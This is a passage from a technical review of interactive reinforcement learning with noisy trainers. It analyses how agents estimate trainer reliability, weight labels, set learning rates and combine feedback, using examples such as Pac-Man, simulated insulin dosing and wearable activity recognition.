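The trainer's distribution then becomes Beta(90 + R, 10 + W), with an average of (90 + R)/(100 + R + W). The second step recomputes the probability that each action is best, again using the reward-based policy as the prior. It multiplies an action's prior by e^(w × n), where w is the average of log(C/(1 − C)) over the trainer's distribution. With several trainers, it sums their w × n values before taking the exponential.

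This method is variational inference, which approximates a complicated joint distribution by a product of simpler ones. Here, it treats the trainers' reliabilities and the best actions as independent given the labels, and adjusts its estimate of each in turn to fit those labels.

For the same five labels, with p = 0.3 and no other labels from this trainer, Beta(90, 10) gives a weight w of about 2.24, so a net count of 3 multiplies the odds that the move is best by more than 800. The probability that the move is best rises from 0.3 to over 0.99, while the average of the trainer's C stays at about 0.90. Given the same labels, the older method would have classified the move as bad and the trainer as adversarial.

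Here the agent's prior opinion of the trainer decided the direction, and that opinion can be wrong too. Suppose the trainer's true C is 0.3 and the agent could tell which labels were correct. After 100 labels, the average would still be (90 + 30)/200 = 0.60. It would take 200 labels to bring it down to 0.5, where the agent stops believing the trainer's labels, and 1,000 labels to reach about 0.35. It may take even longer in practice, because an agent that trusts a bad trainer raises its opinion of the moves the trainer approves of, and then counts some of the bad labels as correct.

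Erskine and colleagues expect the distribution over C to make the method more robust when labels are scarce. That protection comes mainly from the prior, whose 100 imaginary labels keep a handful of real ones from pushing C to 0 or 1. The weight w does not shrink just because C is uncertain. Beta(4, 1) and Beta(400, 100) both have a mean of 0.8, but w is about 1.83 for the first and 1.39 for the second. The first is larger because the log-odds grow very quickly as C approaches 1, and the wider distribution puts more probability on those extreme values.

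In Pac-Man tests with true C values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, agents that estimated C did well at all four levels, while agents that always assumed 0.8 did poorly when that was wrong. The estimating agents evidently received enough labels to correct a starting value of 0.9 even when the true value was 0.2.

The best result, though, came from an agent that assumed the true value of C, 0.8, instead of estimating it. Erskine and colleagues conclude that if a trainer's C is known, it is better to use it. This makes sense because the agent can weight the labels properly from the first game instead of using part of its training to estimate how reliable each trainer is. A team that can test its trainers beforehand, on moves whose quality it already knows, should probably do so.

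### Which actions to ask about

Good trainers are expensive, so Erskine and colleagues also had the agent choose which actions to get feedback on. After an episode, it calculates how uncertain it is about each action it took and requests feedback on the most uncertain ones. The calculation combines past labels with the agent's Q-value estimates, which are treated as less certain for actions it has tried less often.

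Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is highest for a yes-or-no question when the probability is 0.5. But if a state has four actions, an agent with no information gives each action a probability of 0.25. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale the probability so that the measure peaks at one divided by the number of actions.

They compared this with asking about random actions, using four simulated trainers with C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. They scored each method by the area under the learning curve, which is higher when an agent learns faster. In Pac-Man, the score was 547 without feedback, 632 with random questions and 661 with chosen ones. In a game where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, choosing the questions made almost no difference (209.8 compared with 209.2). On the most constrained of four frozen-lake maps, where the agent has to pass through narrow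 gaps, choosing the questions raised the score from 19.1 to 26.4. On an open map with many routes, the score rose only from 32.9 to 34.8. The researchers think an agent in an open setting may be uncertain simply because several actions are fine, and asking about them doesn't help much.

The most useful questions for learning the task can also be poor ones for testing the trainers. If the agent gives an action a 50% chance of being best, a trainer with C = 0.9 and one with C = 0.3 are equally likely to call it "right", so the label doesn't help tell them apart. If the agent is 95% sure the action is best, the chances are 86% and 32%. It might therefore be worth mixing in some questions whose answers the agent is fairly sure of.

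In the most realistic test, the agent chose insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments. The agent's inputs were the current blood glucose level, recent carbohydrates, the insulin still active in the body and the time of day. Five simulated trainers, with C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, each gave feedback about 10% of the time. An existing insulin controller supplied the correct answers used to generate their feedback.

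The table shows the percentage of time that glucose stayed within the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, averaged over five runs. The figures cover all 2,000 training episodes, including the early ones, when the agent had learned little.

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

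Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, which added 13 to 24 percentage points. Choosing the questions added another 5 to 8. The experiment doesn't show how much the reliability estimates contributed, because it had no comparison with an agent that received the same feedback but assumed a fixed C. It also covered only three of the simulator's 30 virtual patients.

### Real people and larger problems

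All the trainers in the Bristol experiments were simulated, and they made errors at a fixed rate and independently of each other, exactly as the formulas assume. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Cederborg and colleagues validated Advise on human trainers, but their study assumed C = 0.7 for everyone, so it did not test whether an agent can estimate a real person's C. Erskine and colleagues list collecting data from humans as future work.

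The Bristol agents were also tabular, meaning they stored a separate value for every action in every state. Even the glucose task fit in such a table because the researchers divided each measurement into a few ranges and allowed only six doses. A tabular agent can't apply a label from one state to a similar state. In a large problem, most states would have no labels, and the agent would rarely have enough experience of any one state to judge a trainer by it.

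*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, applies the same basic idea using a neural network, which can generalise between similar states. The network treats the true quality of an action as a hidden variable behind the "right" and "wrong" labels. It did as well as or better than the comparison methods on average over several settings, although these tests were also simulated.

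A single C per trainer may be too simple. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz based their method, REPaIR, on the idea that the quality of feedback can depend on the state and action, as with a vision system that cannot detect objects beyond a certain range. Suppose a Pac-Man trainer is right 95% of the time when the ghost is far away and 45% of the time when it is close. If the two situations are equally common, the trainer's overall C is 0.70, and the agent will put too little weight on labels given when the ghost is far away and far too much on those given when it is close. Yamagata and colleagues proposed estimating C separately for groups of states. This would reveal the difference, but each estimate would be based on fewer labels.

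## What does the number of labels say about the precision of the estimate?

The 2021 Bristol method estimates a trainer's C separately for each state and action the agent visits, and some of these estimates are much more precise than others. One might come from forty labels on a move the agent has tried hundreds of times, and another from a single label on a move it has barely tried. To average them sensibly, the agent needs a measure of each one's precision, which it can't calculate directly because the true C is unknown.

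In 2021, Yamagata and colleagues therefore used two substitutes. One is the number of labels the trainer has given in that state, across all actions. The other is the sum of the absolute Q-values in that state, as a sign of how much the agent has learned there. They multiply the two:

precision of the local estimate = labels in the state × sum of absolute Q-values in the state.

For example, Q-values of 20, 10, 5 and −5 add up to 40 if we ignore the minus sign, so six labels give 240 and twelve give 480. These numbers don't equal one divided by the expected squared error, but the agent only uses their ratios, so a constant factor makes no difference.

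Yamagata and colleagues had already multiplied the same two quantities in the 2019 system for the wearable device, under the name "accuracy". Neither paper explains why the two should be multiplied. The 2021 paper says only that the rule works well in practice and could be improved.

### Why multiply?

The product is surprising because precisions normally add. Suppose two teams check a trainer with C = 0.8 against an answer key, one using 5 labels and the other using 10 different ones. Their estimates have precisions of about 31 and 62. The best weighted average of the two has a precision of about 94, the same as a single check with 15 labels.

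Adding works here because each team has its own estimate of C. The labels and the agent's knowledge of the game, however, are both needed for a single estimate. Even a thousand labels are no help if the agent has no information about which moves are good, because it can't check whether any label is correct, and perfect knowledge of the game is no help if there are no labels to check.

A short calculation, which is not in either paper, supports the product. Suppose a trainer labels n different moves once each, and the agent gives each of them the same probability p of being the best move. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, so that moves the agent rates at 0.7 really are best 70% of the time. The probability that a label reads "right" is then

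q = p × C + (1 − p) × (1 − C),

because the trainer either correctly approves of a best move or mistakenly approves of another one. The share of labels that read "right" is an estimate of q, with an expected squared error of q(1 − q)/n. The agent can put this share into the equation and solve for C. But q changes by only 2p − 1 times as much as C does, so any error in q grows by a factor of 1/(2p − 1) on the way. Squaring that factor and taking the reciprocal of the result gives

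precision = n × (2p − 1)² / (q(1 − q)).

The precision of the estimate is the number of labels multiplied by the Fisher information of one label, which depends on how well the agent can judge the moves.

If C = 0.8 and the agent knows for certain which moves are best (p = 1), the factor is 6.25. At p = 0.7, it is only 0.68, so 25 labels are about as informative as 2.7 labels at p = 1. With 25 labels, the estimate of C is typically off by 24 percentage points at p = 0.7, compared with 8 at p = 1.

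| Probability that the move is best (p) | Share of labels reading "right" (q) | 25 labels are worth this many at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 13.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 25 |

At p = 0.5, even a million labels would be useless for estimating C. The precision is zero if either factor is zero, which would not be true if the factors were added.

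A label is as informative at a probability below 0.5 as at one equally far above it, so 0.25 counts the same as 0.75. An untrained Pac-Man agent gives each move a probability of 0.25, and 25 labels are then worth about 4.4. The Bristol rule gives these labels no weight while the Q-values are still zero, which is a little too strict.

Addition is still correct for combining evidence about different moves. If a trainer has labelled 25 moves at p = 0.7 and another 10 at p = 1, together they provide about as much information as 12.7 labels on known moves.

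The 2025 method by Erskine and colleagues, which gives each trainer a beta distribution, has no factor for the agent's knowledge, so every label adds one full count to the distribution. Suppose a trainer labels 100 moves once each, in states with two possible moves, and the agent gives each move a 50% chance of being best. These labels contain no information about C. But the method starts from Beta(90, 10), which assumes the trainer is reliable, so it rates the approved moves at about 0.90 and the others at about 0.10, and then counts about 90 of the 100 labels as correct. The distribution becomes roughly Beta(180, 20), and the uncertainty about C shrinks from 3 percentage points to about 2 only because of that starting assumption.

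### What are repeated labels worth?

The calculation above assumed that every label was about a different move. If all the labels are about one move, the agent's opinion of that move is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them.

Suppose p = 0.7 and C = 0.8 again, with so many labels on one move that chance hardly matters. If the agent's opinion of the move is right, the 2021 method estimates C at about 0.8. If it is wrong, which happens 30% of the time, the estimate is about 0.2. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.108, so the precision is about 9, no matter how many labels there are. 500 labels on 500 different moves would give a precision of about 340. The Bristol rule treats labels on one move and labels on different moves alike if the Q-values are the same.

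The trainer's own mistakes can repeat too, as Cederborg and colleagues acknowledged. A trainer might have a fixed opinion of every move, be right about 80% of the moves, and never press the wrong button. Ten "right" labels from this trainer on one move would reflect a single judgment, so together they should multiply the odds that the move is best by 4. Advise would multiply the odds by 4 for each label, or by about a million in total.

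Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, asked 45 crowdworkers to rate 100 short clips of a robot arm reaching for a button as "good" or "bad". The workers then rated the same clips again without being told they were repeats. On average, they gave the same answer 76.3% of the time.

This sets an upper limit on their reliability. If each clip has one right answer, then whenever someone changes their answer, exactly one of the two is wrong. They changed 23.7% of the answers, so at least 11.9% of all answers were wrong, and the average C was at most about 0.88. It doesn't set a lower limit, because someone can give the same wrong answer both times.

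Some workers also changed their standards. For 15 of the 45, the overall pattern of answers differed significantly between the two sessions, even though the clips were identical and the whole task took about half an hour. So collecting more labels from one person may mean averaging over slightly different standards.

Sometimes the system itself produces the repetition. In the wearable-device experiment, a camera or infrared sensor served as a trainer by comparing its prediction of the wearer's activity with the device's. If the device's less demanding features gave the same answer as the sensor, the system recorded a "right" label for those features and a "wrong" label for the more demanding ones. One comparison therefore added two labels, and a single sensor error could have made both labels wrong.

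### Do large Q-values mean that the agent knows the best move?

The sum of absolute Q-values is a worse substitute than the label count. If the ghost has cornered Pac-Man and every move leads to capture, all four Q-values are close to −500 and their absolute values sum to about 2,000, but the agent has no reason to prefer any move. In a state where the agent has learned only that moving right earns about 10 points, and the other three Q-values are still zero, the sum is about 10, but the agent gives "right" a probability of over 99% with the settings of the 2021 experiment.

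The Bristol rule gives a label in the first state 200 times as much weight as a label in the second, but by the calculation above, a label in the second state should count more than five times as much as one in the first. The weight should depend on how well the agent can tell the moves apart, and large Q-values don't guarantee that it can.

The reward function can also distort the weights. The wearable device received its whole reward, always a penalty, at the end of each 20-minute episode. Part of the penalty was the square of the ratio of power used to a target, so this part was four times as large when the device used twice the target as when it met the target. Absolute Q-values would therefore tend to be largest when the device had already used too much power, and labels from those states would get extra weight whether or not the agent had learned which action to take there.

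Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that their measure works only if the Q-values start at or near zero. Some designers start them high to encourage the agent to try everything. The sum would then be large at the beginning, when the agent knows least. Multiplying all rewards by a constant is less of a problem, because the constant cancels out of the ratios.

The agent could measure this more directly by putting the probability it already calculates for each move, along with its current estimate of C, into the formula above. However, these probabilities depend on a "temperature" setting that controls how much the agent explores, so a probability of 0.99 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is right 99% of the time.

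Overconfidence of this kind limits the precision, even though the product of labels and Q-values would keep growing. In the earlier example, an agent that was right about 90% of moves but treated its opinions as certain estimated C at 0.74 for a trainer whose true C was 0.8. The squared error can't fall below 0.06² = 0.0036, so the precision can't exceed about 280. If the agent is right about only 60% of moves, the limit is about 17.

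### Why do some moves get more labels than others?

Simulated trainers usually give labels at random times. People don't, and their reasons affect what the label count means.

In the studies reported in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), people trained a virtual dog to chase away approaching rats. They could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 sessions, volunteers usually rewarded correct moves and stayed silent after incorrect ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both, and in 6 they mostly punished errors and ignored correct moves. The researchers had recruited some volunteers from dog-training communities, where rewards-only training is common. Crowdworkers who trained the same dog usually responded to both correct and incorrect moves in about 85% of sessions.

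Silence from a reward-focused trainer is quite informative, even though it leaves a move's label count at zero. Loftin and colleagues describe such a trainer as staying silent after 10% of the moves the trainer considers correct and 90% of those the trainer considers incorrect. If the trainer misjudges 8.5% of moves, the average error rate the researchers estimated for their volunteers, silence follows about 17% of correct moves and 83% of incorrect ones. Silence therefore divides the odds that a move was correct by about five.

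Loftin and colleagues built an algorithm that infers each trainer's habits from moves it has already learned, then uses those habits to interpret the trainer's silence. With real users, it learned the complete task in significantly fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. A trainer's precision should probably also reflect these silences, at least once the agent has learned what they mean.

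Selective silence also makes C depend on how often the agent is right. After a correct move, 99% of this trainer's labels are correct. After an incorrect move, only 54% are, because the trainer usually keeps quiet when they notice the error. If the agent makes correct moves 25% of the time, the trainer labels about 33 of every 100 moves, with a C of 0.82. Once the agent is right 90% of the time, the trainer labels about 77 of every 100 moves, with a C of 0.98. The trainer misjudges moves exactly as often as before, so it would be a mistake to treat the early and late labels as repeated measurements of one fixed C.

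Other people give less feedback as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) mentions several earlier studies that observed this. The trainers may have been tired, but they may also have been responding to how much better a move was than the agent's usual behaviour. Praise would then fade once the agent made the good move every time. Losing feedback on mastered moves makes C harder to estimate, because those are the moves on which the agent can best check a trainer.

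MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same move differently depending on what the agent did before. Crowdworkers watched a virtual dog walk to a goal three times and rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50. On the third walk, the dog always took a safe but roundabout route. The table shows the average rating of its first step on that walk.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Average rating of the same step |
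|---|---|
| Walked through the forbidden area | 9.8 |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People approved of the step when it was an improvement and disapproved of it otherwise. The experiment doesn't show that they would have commented more or less often, because everyone had to rate every step. But judging the same step differently over time is a serious problem for counting labels. If a trainer praises a step ten times early on and criticizes it ten times later, the net label count is zero and the 2021 method puts its local estimate of C at 0.5. Because there are 20 labels, the rule treats this estimate as fairly precise. The trainer appears to be guessing at random, although they may have rewarded progress consistently.

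Delayed feedback can also attach a label to the wrong action. MacGlashan and colleagues put typical human reaction times at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would make 6 to 24 decisions before the feedback arrived. They compensated by applying the feedback to an earlier action. Without this correction, the number of labels would be right, but many would count towards the wrong action.

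Loftin and colleagues point out that even the number of button presses after a single move is ambiguous, because several presses in a row could express certainty about the move or just frustration with the agent. Their algorithms count only the last press after each move, which also lets people correct a mistaken press.

Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, measured several of these habits in the same 22 people, who judged a robot arm as it learned to put a cup over a small target. About half of them didn't respond to every action, all of them responded with some delay, and about nine in ten leaned slightly towards praise. One participant described tolerating failed attempts at first and becoming stricter once the robot had improved, much as the crowdworkers did with the virtual dog.

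The participants weren't very good at judging how accurate their own feedback was. Eight of them rated their accuracy at 99% or higher, and across the group, self-rated and measured accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.33, not statistically significant with so few people). So asking trainers how reliable they are probably can't replace measuring their reliability.

Huang and colleagues measure accuracy by dividing the number of correct labels by the number of all actions, including those without a label. Someone who labels half the actions and gets 90% of those labels right would score only 0.45. This measure is C multiplied by L, so a low score could mean that a person makes many mistakes or just labels few actions.

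### Is more feedback better for learning?

Having more labels doesn't necessarily help the agent learn its task. In simulations, *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found that more frequent feedback often made no noticeable difference to performance, while more consistent feedback made an important difference.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) varied only the frequency of feedback. They trained simulated robot arms with two to seven joints to reach a target. A simulated teacher checked between 0% and 99% of the agent's steps. When a checked step had moved the arm away from the target, the agent undid it and tried another.

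No single feedback frequency was best on all five tasks. On one four-joint arm, checking 99% of steps helped a lot at first. When the fastest agents were down to a 50% failure rate, agents with this much feedback failed about 50 percentage points less often than agents with none, but their best result over the whole of training was about 3 points worse. On the seven-joint arm, the same frequency raised the failure rate by 61 points early on, at the 25% mark, while checking 30% of steps lowered it by 17.

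Harnack and colleagues suspect that a teacher who catches nearly every mistake makes the task too easy during training, so the agent rarely experiences bad positions and doesn't learn how to get out of them. They suggest changing the feedback frequency as the agent improves. On a two-joint arm, they started without feedback, moved to 50% and ended at 99%. Performance over the whole of training was better than with any fixed frequency.

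The timing of feedback also matters for estimating reliability, though Harnack and colleagues did not study this. A schedule that increases feedback over time would deliver most of the labels when the agent knows the task well enough to check them. On the four-joint arm, heavy feedback helped early and hurt later, so the best schedule for learning would deliver most of the labels early, when the agent was least able to judge the trainer.

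## How does precision set the learning rate?

The Bristol agents use two learning rates. The step size for the Q-values is fixed, at 0.1 in the 2019 system and 0.05 in the 2021 one. The step size for a trainer's overall C varies, and precision determines it. After each local estimate of C, the agent moves the trainer's running average part of the way towards it:

new average = old average + rate × (local estimate − old average).

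A precise local estimate should move the average further than an imprecise one. Early in training, when the average is based on little evidence, any estimate should also move it further than it would later.

### The rate with the smallest expected error

In 2021, Yamagata and colleagues chose the rate that makes the new average as precise as possible. If the rate is a, the error of the new average is a mixture of two errors:

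new error = (1 − a) × old error + a × local error.

Squaring this gives one term for each error and a third term that contains their product. The third term drops out if the two errors are independent and at least one of them averages zero. Let G be the precision of the old average, called the accumulated precision, and g the precision of the local estimate. Since precision is one divided by the expected squared error,

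expected squared error of the new average = (1 − a)²/G + a²/g.

A high rate lets in too much of the local error, and a low rate keeps too much of the old one. The derivative is zero when a/g = (1 − a)/G, which gives

a = g / (g + G).

The rate is therefore the local precision divided by the sum of the local and accumulated precisions. If the two precisions are equal, the average moves halfway. If the accumulated precision is nine times the local one, it moves a tenth of the way. The precision of the new average is the same sum, G + g, which becomes the accumulated precision for the next update.

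The same formula gives the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a quantity, such as a spacecraft's position, from noisy measurements. The gain is the fraction of the gap between prediction and measurement that the filter corrects.

At each update, the 2021 method also multiplies the old accumulated precision by a decay factor of 0.98 before adding the local precision. The table shows three updates for a trainer whose average starts at 0.5 with an accumulated precision of 1.

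| Local estimate of C | Local precision | Accumulated precision before the update | Rate | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.98 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 4.92 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The learning rate falls at the second update because the agent has more evidence by then. It rises again at the third because the new estimate is four times as precise as the earlier ones.

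In the real algorithm, the starting value of 0.5 matters much less than it does here. The method measures local precision by multiplying label counts by Q-values, which easily gives numbers in the hundreds. With a local precision of 240 and a starting precision of 1, the first rate is 240/241, so the first local estimate replaces the 0.5 almost completely. The first few rates depend on the scale of the local precisions because the starting precision doesn't change with that scale. The scale cancels out of the rate only once the average includes some evidence.

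### Why old estimates fade

According to the derivation, the decay factor should be 1, which would weight every local estimate by its precision, no matter how old it was. Yamagata and colleagues chose 0.98 because a trainer's true C may change over time and because their measure of local precision is imperfect. Without decay, the accumulated precision would keep growing until new estimates hardly moved the average.

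If every local estimate has the same precision g, the accumulated precision levels off at g/0.02 = 50g. The rate then settles at g/(g + 50g) = 1/51. Each update multiplies the weight of earlier estimates by 50/51, so an estimate loses half its weight after 35 updates. If a game takes 15 moves and the trainer has labelled all of them, 35 updates take a little over two games.

A fixed rate of 1/51 also limits how precise the average can become. If the local errors are independent, the average is about as precise as a plain average of 101 local estimates, even after many thousands of updates.

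The local precisions tend to grow during training because labels accumulate and the Q-values move away from zero. If the precisions grow by 2% per update, the learning rate settles at about 1/26 instead of 1/51. The higher rate seems useful because it discounts early estimates faster, and those come from an agent that had learned little about the game.

The decay factor discounts old estimates, but not the old labels that go into new estimates. Suppose a trainer labels a good move 20 times, 18 of them correctly, and then gets tired and starts guessing. Ten more labels, five of them correct, bring the total to 23 correct out of 30. Even if the agent correctly classifies the move as good, its newest local estimate is 0.77, although the trainer's current C is 0.5. The decay factor weights this estimate heavily because it is recent, but most of the labels behind it are old. To follow a trainer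 whose reliability changes, the agent would also need to discount older labels when it counts them.

### The 2019 rule

The rule that Yamagata and colleagues used in 2019 was simpler and did not come from minimising an error. It starts from a base rate of 1/16 and scales it by two ratios:

rate = 1/16 × (labels in this state / average labels) × (sum of absolute Q-values in this state / average sum).

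The averages are running averages over the states the agent has visited, and the rate can't exceed 1. Suppose the averages are 6 labels and a Q-value sum of 20. A state with 12 labels and a sum of 40 gets a rate of 1/4, while a state with 3 labels and a sum of 10 gets 1/64.

This rule compares a state with a typical state. The 2021 rule compares it with all the evidence so far, so only the 2021 rate falls as evidence accumulates. The next table shows the rates when every local estimate has the same precision and the 2021 method starts with zero accumulated precision.

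| Update | 2019 rule | 2021 rule without decay | 2021 rule with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.063 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10th | 0.063 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50th | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 200th | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

The 2019 rule reacts more slowly at first. If all the local estimates are 0.8, ten updates raise its average only from 0.5 to 0.64, whereas the 2021 average reaches 0.8 at the first update. Later, the 2019 rule is noisier, because its average is only about as precise as a plain average of 31 estimates. Its slow start may not be a drawback, since a single early label can produce a local estimate close to 0 or 1.

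### The activity-recognition experiment

Yamagata and colleagues tested the 2019 rule on a public dataset from a sensor-equipped house, where ten people had followed the same script while wearing a wrist accelerometer. The task was to recognise 20 activities, such as walking, sitting and getting up from a chair, without draining the wearable's battery.

Every five seconds, the agent on the device chose which features to compute from the accelerometer data. The set that took less computation contained the mean, minimum, maximum and number of times the signal crossed zero. The other set added quartiles, histograms and spectral features. The penalty at the end of each 20-minute episode covered both errors and energy use. The energy target came from spreading 10 mAh of battery charge over 30 days.

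The infrared sensors and depth cameras served as the two trainers. Each gave feedback in favour of the low-energy feature set whenever those features agreed with its own reading. If only the high-energy features agreed, it marked the high-energy set "right", provided the device was still below its energy target. Otherwise it gave no feedback.

The agent with two trainers learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and ended with a higher reward. It used less than half as much power as a device that chose its features at random and kept its error rate low, though slightly higher than the random device's. Ordinary Q-learning eventually used less power than the agent with trainers, but after about 15,000 episodes its error rate was close to that of a device that always used the low-power features. Yamagata and colleagues think the error rate varied so much between episodes that it was hard for Q-learning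 to detect the small benefit of the high-power features.

For a real wearable, 15,000 episodes would be nearly seven months of continuous use, so faster learning would matter a lot. But the experiment compared an agent with feedback to agents without it, and the labels also contained direct advice about when the energy-intensive features were worth using. The improvement could have come entirely from that advice, not from the estimates of C or how the agent updated them.

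### Counting the same labels again

The derivation of the 2021 rate assumes that the error in the running average is independent of the error in the new local estimate. This assumption fails as soon as the agent returns to a state. If a trainer labels a move five times and then stops, the agent computes a local estimate from the same five labels each time it makes that move again, and adds the same local precision to the total. After ten visits, the accumulated precision is about nine times what it was after the first, although the trainer has given no new labels. The decay factor limits this inflation to a factor of 50, and without decay it would have no limit.

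The repetition also affects the average itself. Suppose two labelled moves have equally precise local estimates, but the agent makes the first nine times as often as the second. The estimate is 0.2 for the first move, because the agent misjudges it, and 0.8 for the second. Counting each move once would give an average of 0.5, but the running average will hover around 0.26, and the agent will start reversing the trainer's labels.

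Yamagata and colleagues consider it sensible to average over the states and actions that the agent experiences under its current policy, which counts repeated visits. If a trainer is better in some situations than in others, the estimate of the trainer's reliability should reflect the situations the agent keeps meeting. But the formula for the learning rate assumes a single true C, and under that assumption repeated visits add no information.

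Errors can also be related across states, because the agent judges labels by its Q-values, and Q-learning computes each Q-value partly from the values of the states that follow. If the agent overrates one corner of the Pac-Man board, it will tend to overrate several moves that lead there and may misjudge the trainer's labels on all of them. If all the local estimates share an error, changing the learning rate cannot remove it.

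The 2025 method of Erskine and colleagues avoids the repeated counting because its totals include each label only once, however often the agent visits the state. It needs no learning rate or decay factor.

However, the 2025 method adapts slowly if a trainer changes. Suppose 900 labels have confirmed the starting belief that C is 0.9, and the trainer then begins to guess. Even if the agent can tell which labels are correct, 100 more labels lower its estimate only to about 0.86. With a rate of 1/51, the 2021 method would lower it to about 0.56 after 100 updates towards local estimates that average 0.5. This comparison somewhat favours the 2021 method, because it assumes that the new labels are for moves the trainer had not labelled before.

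### Does the adaptive rate help?

Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 paper compares the adaptive rate with a fixed one, so the benefit of adapting the rate appears to be untested. In the 2021 tests, an agent that estimated C with a constant rate, such as 1/16, might have done just as well.

The published estimates of C can't settle this either, because each curve averages 200 runs, which removes most of the random variation. One of the main purposes of a good learning rate is to reduce that variation within a single run, where the agent has to act on its current estimate.

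Suppose half the local estimates have a precision of 9 and the other half a precision of 1, with independent errors. Weighting them by precision makes their average 2.8 times as precise as weighting them equally. But if the agent gets the precisions backwards and gives the poor estimates nine times the weight of the good ones, equal weighting would be 2.9 times as precise.

The adaptive rate is therefore only as good as its measure of precision, and the sum of Q-values can be a poor measure. A fair test would run the same agent with the adaptive rate and with several fixed rates, then compare the error in C and the reward. It should include trainers whose reliability changes, since the decay factor is partly meant to handle such changes.

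### From a better estimate to faster learning

The learning rate for C affects the agent's performance only by changing how much each label counts. Raising the estimate of C from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the log-odds weight of a label from 0.41 to 1.39, so each label counts 3.4 times as much. An agent that starts with even odds then needs a net label count of about 2.1, instead of about 7.3, to be 95% sure that an action is right.

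Labels come in whole numbers, so the agent needs a net count of 3 or 8. If the trainer's true C is 0.8, each label on a good move adds 0.6 to the net count on average. Reaching 3 therefore takes about 5 labels, and reaching 8 takes about 13. If the trainer responds to one action in five, the agent has to make the move about 25 times to reach 3 and about 67 times to reach 8.

A slow rise in the estimate of C does less damage than you might expect from these numbers, because the agent stores label counts and applies its current estimate to all of them. Labels that arrive while the estimate is still 0.5 have no effect at first, but they gain their full weight once it reaches 0.8, so the agent learns later without losing any information.

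Raising the estimate quickly helps only if the trainer is accurate enough to justify it. If the true C is 0.6 and the agent believes it is 0.8, a net count of 3 makes the agent more than 98% sure of an action that has a 77% chance of being right. The overestimate that Griffith and colleagues tested did no harm, but their trainer labelled half of all moves.

Comparing an agent that estimates C with one that knows the true C from the start shows roughly how much a better learning rate for C could still help. In their 2021 conclusion, Yamagata and colleagues describe their agent as learning almost as fast as one that knows C, which would leave little room for improvement in small Pac-Man. There may be more room when labels are scarce or when the agent takes a long time to learn which moves are good, because the estimate of C is then far from its true value for more of the training.

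## How are judgments from several sources combined?

An agent with several trainers has a separate estimate of C for each, and the trainers' labels will often disagree. Suppose a trainer with C = 0.9 says that a move is right, while two trainers with C = 0.6 say that it is wrong. A majority vote would reject the move, but Bayes' rule gives it an 80% chance of being right.

### Adding up the evidence

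If the move was equally likely to be right or wrong at the start, each label multiplies the odds by its own factor. The first trainer's "right" multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each "wrong" from the other two divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The result is 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, or odds of 4 to 1. In general,

log-odds that the move is right = sum over trainers of (net label count × log-odds weight).

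In the example, this is 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39, which again corresponds to a probability of 0.8. It would take six trainers with C = 0.6 to overrule the one with C = 0.9.

A majority vote among these three trainers would be right 79% of the time, which is worse than following the first trainer alone. The weighted rule always picks the first trainer's answer, so it is right 90% of the time. The other two trainers affect only the agent's confidence in that answer, which is 95% if they both agree with the first trainer and 80% if they both disagree.

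Yamagata and colleagues apply this rule in their 2021 method by multiplying the trainers' feedback policies together.

Reversing the labels of a trainer who is usually wrong can also improve a group's judgment. If two trainers each have C = 0.7 and the agent picks at random when they disagree, the group is right 70% of the time. Adding a third trainer with C = 0.3 raises this to 78% if the agent reverses the third trainer's labels, but lowers it to 62% if the agent counts them as ordinary votes.

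If the eight trainers in the 2021 test had evenly spaced C values and each labelled a move once, their labels would shift the log-odds towards the truth by about 4.3 on average. The three trainers with C values below 0.5 would provide 29% of that shift.

### Trainers who make the same mistakes

Multiplying assumes that the trainers' errors are conditionally independent. Yamagata and colleagues take the rule from *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011), a technical note for the Gaia space mission that discusses the subtleties of this condition. One is that independent trainers can still agree often. Two trainers with C = 0.8 give the same label 68% of the time because both are usually right, so their labels are related, but only through the right answer.

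The rule produces too much confidence when one trainer copies another. If two trainers with C = 0.8 both say "right", the rule gives odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second trainer copied the first, the agent has only one independent judgment, and the odds should be 4 to 1, or 80%.

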